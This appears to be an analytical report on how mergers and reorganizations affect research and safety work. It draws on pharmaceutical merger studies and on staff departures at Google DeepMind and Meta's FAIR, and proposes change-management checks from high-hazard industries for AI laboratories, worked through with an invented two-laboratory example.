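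Some studies are more favorable to mergers. Haucap and Stiebale cite Grabowski and Kyle, who found long-run benefits from drug company acquisitions, mostly among relatively small firms. Bennato and colleagues found that innovation rose at some hard disk companies after the industry went from five manufacturers to three. Bonaimé and Wang (2022), in *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation*, found that drug mergers led to more innovation in labeling and manufacturing, but not to more approvals of new drugs.

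### Fewer independent attempts

A merger could reduce discoveries even if every scientist stayed, because the combined company may pursue fewer approaches to the same problem. Comanor and Scherer made this argument in 2011 and again in a journal article, *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Scherer and Comanor, 2013). They give the example of Isaac Newton, who listed several possible ways for ships to find their longitude. The one he thought least promising eventually won the longitude prize.

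If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

With five teams it is 67%. Comanor and Scherer also simulated research as throwing darts blindly at a board with 100 cells, each worth a different amount. On average, a board was worth about $703,000 in total and its best cell about $335,000, so a company that missed the best cell could lose almost half the value. They add that a single company's attempts are less useful than independent ones if the company favors the same technical approach in all of them.

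The simulation explains how mergers could do harm but does not measure whether they did. It also does not separate the effects of merging from problems that struggling companies already had, and Comanor and Scherer acknowledge that poor research may cause mergers as well as result from them.

There is direct evidence that buyers cancel overlapping projects. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects before and after changes of ownership. Acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were 23.4% less likely to continue than those that didn't. The paper estimates that in 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions, the buyer aimed to eliminate a future competitor.

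Comparing acquired projects with other acquired projects removes some of the bias, since all of them belonged to companies that sold. Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the overlapping projects were already failing, and found that development had not slowed before the sale and that buyers had not paid less for them than for other projects. The result also held for companies with a single drug, so it was not just due to buyers choosing the best of several projects. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, the three economists add that the reduction was about 40% where the buyer faced little competition.

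The motive fits Google's 2023 merger poorly, because Google's parent company already owned both laboratories. But overlap could still lead managers to cancel a project, such as work on one of two methods of testing for deception.

### What happens to the inventors

Ornaghi and Cassi tracked scientists through 513 drug company acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. Scientists at acquired companies became 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points more likely to stop patenting, and 12.2 to 18.9 points more likely to move to another company. The most productive scientists were affected too, so buyers were not simply letting the less productive ones go.

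To estimate the lost output, Ornaghi and Cassi matched each scientist with one who had a similar record at a company that had not been acquired:

- Those who stopped patenting would each have produced about two more patents, more than 30% of their expected career output.
- Those who moved also produced about two fewer patents, a decline of 30%.
- Those who stayed produced almost one fewer. Most of this decline came from scientists who did not work with colleagues from the buyer.

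This design addresses the problem of troubled companies better than the older studies do, because the researchers could choose from thousands of similar scientists. They also controlled for the companies' finances and other characteristics. But a scientist who stops patenting may have retired, or may still work for the company on something that did not lead to a patent.

Other evidence on departures is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22% of inventors at acquired companies went to work for the buyer, but Ornaghi and Cassi suspect this figure comes from an unrepresentative group. They also cite a study by Hussinger in which key inventors were more likely to stay.

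### AstraZeneca after 2010

AstraZeneca's record suggests that reorganizing research can help. The company, formed by a merger in 1999, overhauled its research from about 2011 after a series of failures. It began to judge each project by five questions, including whether the drug acted on the right biological target and was safe enough. It also cut research jobs and moved laboratories. In 2018 its scientists reported in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that the success rate from choosing a drug candidate to completing the final phase of trials had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

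That is a large improvement, but the overhaul may not explain all of it. The earlier period was unusually bad, so some recovery was likely anyway. Since development takes about eight years, many of the drugs that finished trials by 2016 must have started under the old structure. A company can also raise its success rate by attempting fewer projects. For example, 4% of 100 projects and 19% of 21 projects both produce about four drugs, though the company with 21 projects would have wasted much less money.

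AstraZeneca changed how it chose projects at the same time as it changed where people worked and how many it employed. Its results do not show how much each change contributed, and the new questions it used to choose projects might have worked just as well in the old laboratories.

### What carries over to AI

These studies all measure research output, not safety. Most drug patents come from the discovery stage, before human trials, so a fall in patents is weak evidence of how well a company tests its drugs. A drug company also needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, even if a merger has disrupted its internal review. AI companies generally face no equivalent check before release.

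The evidence bears on release decisions mainly through the loss of expertise. Suppose that only two testers know how to draw out a model's knowledge of virology. Each normally has a 15% chance of leaving within a few years, and a reorganization raises this to 30%, an increase in line with Ornaghi and Cassi's estimates. If they decide independently, the chance of losing both rises from

0.15² ≈ 2% to 0.30² = 9%.

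The increase might be smaller in an internal reorganization, because the employer stays the same, but two colleagues often leave together. If one of them moves to another AI company, the public loses less than the former employer does, although the scientists who moved between drug companies became less productive.

### Departures from Google DeepMind and FAIR

Google DeepMind lost several prominent researchers in 2026, but most of the known departures came before the August change of leadership. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a co-inventor of AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of aggressive recruiting, the chance to own shares in a rival before it went public, burnout, and frustration at falling behind. Rumors of a shift of power to California had circulated for months, so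 reorganization may have contributed, but the employees did not give it as the main reason.

Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other researchers left on the day of the announcement. They may have known what was coming, but they could not have been reacting to months under the new structure.

The clearest loss of safety expertise came before the reorganization and had a different cause. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the division's AI safety team, resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Turner had objected internally for months and had tried to get Dean's support. The reorganization could still make such a loss worse, because a safety researcher who was used to taking concerns to Dean would have had to find somebody else by August.

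The timing of departures from Meta's FAIR laboratory is also mixed. Joelle Pineau, who led the lab, announced in April 2025 that she would leave, before that year's reorganizations began. The October job cuts are a much clearer case, because Meta itself decided those people should leave. Yann LeCun announced his departure in November.

The cuts may have removed people who had tested FAIR's Code World Model a month earlier, but Meta's later safety reports are evidence that the company still had, or could hire, people able to run such tests.

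### Gemini's rise and its delays

If Google's 2023 merger had followed the pattern in Ornaghi's study, Google's research should have weakened within about three years. Instead, Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model in late 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. This is evidence against the claim that merging two AI laboratories must damage their research, but it does not show that the merger helped. Google also had enormous computing resources and might have done as well with two laboratories.

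By August 2026 Google had fallen behind again. In May it had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro for release in June, but it missed that date and another in July. Its strongest released model ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on an index kept by Artificial Analysis.

One engineer traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google neglected coding while it concentrated on protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT. Comanor and Scherer's argument may explain this, since a second laboratory with its own priorities might have focused on coding. But Anthropic focused on coding without a second laboratory, so good judgment may have mattered more than the number of attempts.

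The delays also show why it is hard to measure the effects of a reorganization within one company. Another engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is doing badly, the usual "solution is to just do a huge reorg." Reorganizations ordered at low points will often be followed by a recovery, whether or not they help. Gemini 4, for example, came out soon after the August change, but its training had already begun.

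## How to check a reorganization before it is made

Before a reorganization takes effect, a company can look for safety tasks that would be lost, so it does not have to wait for results that are hard to interpret. High-hazard industries call this check management of organizational change, and the law requires it in some of them.

### The procedure

The first step is to decide which changes need a check. HSE's 2003 guide recommends considering every change at least briefly, because one that seems unrelated to safety may affect it indirectly. A senior manager should sponsor the safety side of the plan. Independent experts should challenge it, since the people in charge may be too enthusiastic or too busy to be objective.

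The company then lists everyone the change will affect and the safety tasks they perform. The list should include paperwork and emergency roles, and give the skills and hours each task requires. Staff need to help make the list because they know how they actually do the work. Large companies change almost constantly, so HSE suggests they keep a permanent register of people and safety tasks instead of making a new list for each change.

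The company next maps each task from its old holder to its new one, looking for tasks that nobody has taken over, people with too much to do, and tasks that one person would have to do at the same time. Because a map of routine work can leave out emergencies, HSE also recommends scenario assessments, which test how staff would handle a realistic crisis under the new structure.

The company assesses the transition separately from the finished structure. It can make the change in phases and arrange cover for people in training. It also sets conditions for when it is safe to switch to the new structure, such as what people in new jobs must show they can do, and does not cut staff until it has met those conditions.

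The last step is a review six months to a year after the reorganization. The company should start measuring indicators such as overtime and maintenance backlogs beforehand so that the review has a baseline. Managers should be ready to reverse a decision that turns out to be dangerous, "however uncomfortable this might be."

HSE's guide is voluntary, but following it is one way for British employers to meet their general legal duties. Other versions of the check are compulsory.

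### Who can stop a change

In the United States, OSHA responded to Texas City with a 2009 memorandum that created no new duties. In it, Fairfax explained when the existing rules on hazardous processes would cover a reorganization. For example, a company must review a staffing cut that would leave too few operators to follow the written procedures. It must also review a maintenance budget cut that would change how often it inspects hazardous equipment. OSHA does not approve changes in advance, but its inspectors can issue a citation during or after a change, including when a company reviewed a known hazard but did not act in time.

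Contra Costa County, a center of oil refining near San Francisco, has stricter rules. Refineries and chemical plants must make the check before they reorganize operations, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. Any staffing change that lasts more than 90 days counts as permanent and requires a check. According to Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024), companies must consult employees and their representatives, which "requires more than simply informing employees." The county recommends including both groups on the team that makes the check. Workers cannot veto a reorganization, but if managers disagree with the team's findings, the written record must show it. The county's health department enforces the rules.

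A similar rule from the California Department of Industrial Relations covers all refineries in the state. It requires a written assessment before an employer reduces staffing or increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more, if the change will last over 90 days. The refinery manager or a designee must certify the assessment. A manager could block a change by refusing to sign, but may also be the person who proposed it. The rule also lets the operator in charge of a unit shut it down if it becomes dangerous, and a reorganization does not remove that power.

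British nuclear operators face the strictest version of this check. Under the license condition reproduced in *LC 36*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), they must control any change to their structure or resources that may affect safety, including changes at corporate headquarters. They should assign each change to one of four categories without counting the precautions they plan to take. ONR expects to formally agree to the most serious changes before they go ahead. Operators must submit changes in the second category at least 20 working days in advance, and ONR can then hold them for review. Lesser changes go into a register that inspectors sample.

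ONR can also order an operator to halt a change, although it expects to do so rarely. This power is part of the license, whereas the advance agreements are usually administrative arrangements between ONR and the operator, with no formal legal basis of their own.

| Rules | Who makes the check | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| HSE guide | The company, with staff and independent reviewers | Senior managers |
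| OSHA memorandum | The company | Managers; OSHA can only issue citations |
| Contra Costa County | The company, in consultation with employees and their representatives | Managers, who must record any disagreement with the team |
| California refinery rule | A team with employee participation | The refinery manager, by refusing to certify it |
| British nuclear license | The operator, with independent challenge | The operator's board or executives; ONR |

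Google's plan to move about 90 responsibility staff to global affairs would be hard to classify under the nuclear system. ONR's examples put a transfer of responsibilities between departments in the third category, but a change involving more than one business unit in the first. ONR expects operators to choose the higher category in borderline cases, so the move would probably have needed the agreement of an equivalent AI regulator.

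### Two laboratories and ten tasks

North and South, the invented laboratories that lost a biology test when they merged, could have used this procedure. Suppose that their managers list ten tasks involved in releasing a model and compare the current holders with a draft plan for the merged laboratory:

| Task | North | South | Draft plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model needs a full review | Test lead | Test lead | North's test lead |
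| Run biological-risk tests | One biologist | Biology team | **None:** each laboratory lists the other |
| Run cyberattack tests | Security team | Contractor | North's security team |
| Confirm that testers have the final version | Test engineer | Test engineer | South's test engineer |
| Compare results with the thresholds | Safety director | Safety committee | Safety director |
| Write the safety case | Safety director | Safety committee | Safety director |
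| Approve the release | Head of North | Head of South | Head of the merged laboratory |
| Hold the veto | Safety director | Safety committee | **Two:** safety director and safety committee |
| Receive staff concerns | Deputy head | A senior researcher, informally | **None:** the deputy's post disappears and the researcher is leaving |
| Restrict or withdraw a released model | Incident lead | Incident lead | South's incident lead |

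No one is responsible for the biology tests or for staff concerns. The second gap is easier to miss because nobody at South ever wrote down that people took their worries to a particular researcher. The planners could have learned this only by asking the staff.

The veto has two holders. This may be an advantage if either can stop a release alone, because a model would then have to satisfy both. But the draft could also mean that both must agree to stop a release, which would be a weaker safeguard than either laboratory had before.

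The map can also reveal overwork. Suppose that in the month before a launch, the safety director needs 20 hours a week to compare results with thresholds, 15 to write the safety case and five for duties connected with the veto. If handing over work during the merger takes another ten, the total is

20 + 15 + 5 + 10 = 50 hours a week.

Each task has a holder, but the director may not have time to do all of them well.

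A scenario can expose a different problem. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a tester discovers that the final version of a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. The launch is at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Repeating the tests takes 30 hours, analyzing them eight, revising the safety case 12, and gathering everyone who must discuss a delay ten. If each step depends on the one before, the total is

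30 + 8 + 12 + 10 = 60 hours.

The laboratory would have three hours to spare, but only if people worked through the nights. Contra Costa Health recommends a similar exercise, called time sequencing analysis, to find out whether a plant's operators could do everything required of them in an emergency. Here the exercise would show that someone on call should be able to postpone the launch before investigating.

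Before the merger takes effect, the laboratories would therefore have to settle several points:

- A named person accepts responsibility for the biology tests and has access to the unreleased model.
- A written rule allows either the safety director or the safety committee to stop a release alone.
- Somebody outside the merged laboratory receives staff concerns.
- Another qualified employee takes over the safety case.
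- An employee on call has the authority to postpone a launch.
- The old holders hand over all unfinished reviews, including their doubts, as British banks expect of departing senior managers.

These conditions need not delay the whole merger. The researchers could start working together while each laboratory kept its old release process. For large changes, ONR suggests hold points, where the operator waits until it has finished the necessary preparations. It also mentions shadow working, in which people try out the planned arrangements before relying on them. The new biology team could test one model alongside the old teams, and the laboratory could compare the results.

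Such a map is also useful to executives who want a merger to give each decision one owner, because it shows whether the plan would do so. Under the draft, North and South would have had a single head to approve releases, which is an improvement if they are building one model together. But the draft would also have made it less clear who could stop a release.

HSE's usual review after six to 12 months might be too late for an AI laboratory. The merged laboratory could hold its first review right after its first release and a second within a year, to catch slower effects such as staff departures.

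### Does the check prevent accidents?

There is very little direct evidence that checking a reorganization beforehand prevents accidents. According to undated testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, Contra Costa County had an accident in 2000, a year after its safety ordinance became law, but no accident with a comparable impact had happened at a fixed facility there between then and the testimony. But the ordinance also requires hazard studies, investigations and audits, so the check on reorganizations may have contributed little to this record.

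In August 2012, the Chevron refinery in Richmond, a city in the county, had a chemical release and fire. Richmond had applied the same requirements to its own plants since 2002, according to Contra Costa Health. The fire shows that a good period under these rules can end in a serious accident, but it does not prove that the check on reorganizations failed, because refinery fires have many causes.

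California wrote its statewide refinery rule in response to that fire. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board reports "significant improvements in safety performance" in its *Notice of Proposed Action*, which announced a hearing for January 2026, but also an elevated rate of disruptions that have led to excess emissions, fires or injuries. The board was judging its own rule, and the rule covers much more than reorganizations.

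Accident counts would reveal little even if the check were the only thing that had changed. California has 11 refineries, and the rule took effect in October 2017. If each refinery would normally have a major accident once every 50 years, which is an invented rate, the expected number over nine years is

11 × 9 / 50 ≈ 2.

A rule that prevented half of them would reduce the expected number to one, and chance alone could easily account for the difference.

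It would be easier to find out whether the check finds tasks that would be left without a holder. A company could count those it found before each reorganization and those it discovered only afterward. If the check regularly found gaps that managers had missed, it would be worth doing even without proof that it had prevented an accident. The count would not show how many of those gaps staff would have noticed and fixed anyway.

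### Paperwork, secrecy and speed

A check can become a form that managers fill in after they have decided. In 1998, the year BP merged with Amoco, the Chemical Manufacturers Association published *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change*, an eight-step toolkit that includes a final review of whether the plant is ready for the change. The toolkit was voluntary, and BP did not use anything like it at Texas City.

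Some of the binding rules try to prevent this. Contra Costa Health wants checklists to prompt discussion rather than replace it, and ONR tells inspectors to interview staff and examine a sample of changes. An AI company could make its check harder to ignore by delaying a merger until the new holder of each release task had personally accepted that task. This would take more effort than signing a form, but ten tasks are few enough to manage. None of this helps much if senior executives are determined to go ahead whatever the check finds.

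Secrecy is a harder problem, because executives often plan mergers in small groups. They may fear that rivals will recruit their researchers or that a leak will disrupt negotiations with another company. Such secrecy seems incompatible with a check that depends on asking staff how they work.

If the company already keeps a register of safety tasks, a few people can draft the map in secret, and the staff can correct it after the announcement but before the change takes effect. California's refinery rule allows employers to require confidentiality agreements from employee representatives who see trade secrets. ONR expects operators to approach it before they begin the legally required consultation on redundancies, so a regulator can be involved while a plan is still confidential.

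This approach works only if staff have enough time between the announcement and the change. Google's staff apparently had a few weeks before the responsibility team's planned move, which might have been long enough to correct a map of ten tasks. A company that puts a new structure into effect on the day it announces it leaves no time for corrections.

The objection about speed has some force too. Major AI models come out about every 110 days, according to figures cited in Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. ONR's minimum notice of 20 working days is about 28 calendar days, or

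28 / 110 ≈ 25%

of that interval. It is also longer than the 16 days or so between Gemini 4 releases.

The notice period would delay only the reorganization, and the company could keep releasing models under the old structure. Most changes would not need a notice period, since minor ones would only go into a register. The delay could hurt the company most when executives want a new structure to catch up with a rival. It would also prolong any confusion in the old structure by a month.

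*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) argues that a check tied to particular events is inadequate for teams that build software with AI, because their risks can change between releases, for example when a supplier updates a model. The paper recommends continuous monitoring. It also gives each neglected risk an owner, a signal that should trigger a response and somebody with authority to contain the problem. The same three entries would be useful in a register of release tasks. But continuous monitoring would complement a check on mergers rather than replace it, since executives know about a merger in advance.

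Frequent reorganization is another reason to make the check, because several small changes can together weaken an organization that would have coped with any one of them. ONR therefore expects operators to review the combined effect of successive changes. A version of the check for AI divisions would also need to cover short-lived arrangements. The Californian rules cover only changes lasting more than 90 days, except for preparations for strikes, and Meta's AGI Foundations unit lasted less than three months.

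Employers also worry that workers will cause delays. An oil industry group sued over California's refinery rule in 2019, and the state agreed in a settlement to propose amendments. Under the proposal, an employer that gave advance notice could go ahead with a safety review even if the union had not chosen a representative or the representative had not taken part. The employer would still have to consider what participating workers said. AI companies could adopt the same compromise, with a short comment deadline that still gives testers time to read the map.

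### Existing duties and proposals for AI

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a procedure for checking in advance how a reorganization would affect safety. The most similar requirement is that OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that California must receive at least three weeks' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit agrees to major changes to the company's structure or mission.

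Three weeks is about 15 working days, close to ONR's 20. But notice of a change is different from an assessment of its effect on safety, and these terms might not cover a merger of two research teams. The attorneys general would also need specialist help to recognize that a reorganization had left no one responsible for a biology test.

Gomez and colleagues come closer to proposing a check. They want AI companies to consider internal audit teams that report to the board. Such a team could examine decision rights, the approvals a model needs before release, and how staff escalate concerns. North and South's ten tasks cover much the same subjects. The paper rates governance audits as the slowest to become outdated because governance structures "change infrequently," which is doubtful for Meta in 2025 or Google in 2026.

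The proposal could still be a good starting point. Auditors with access to organization charts, internal reports and staff could keep the register of release tasks up to date. One of the paper's options is a rapid review outside the regular schedule, which a company could require before any merger of its research teams. Since the auditors would report to the board, they could also warn the directors if executives tried to go ahead with the merger while a release task had no one assigned to it.
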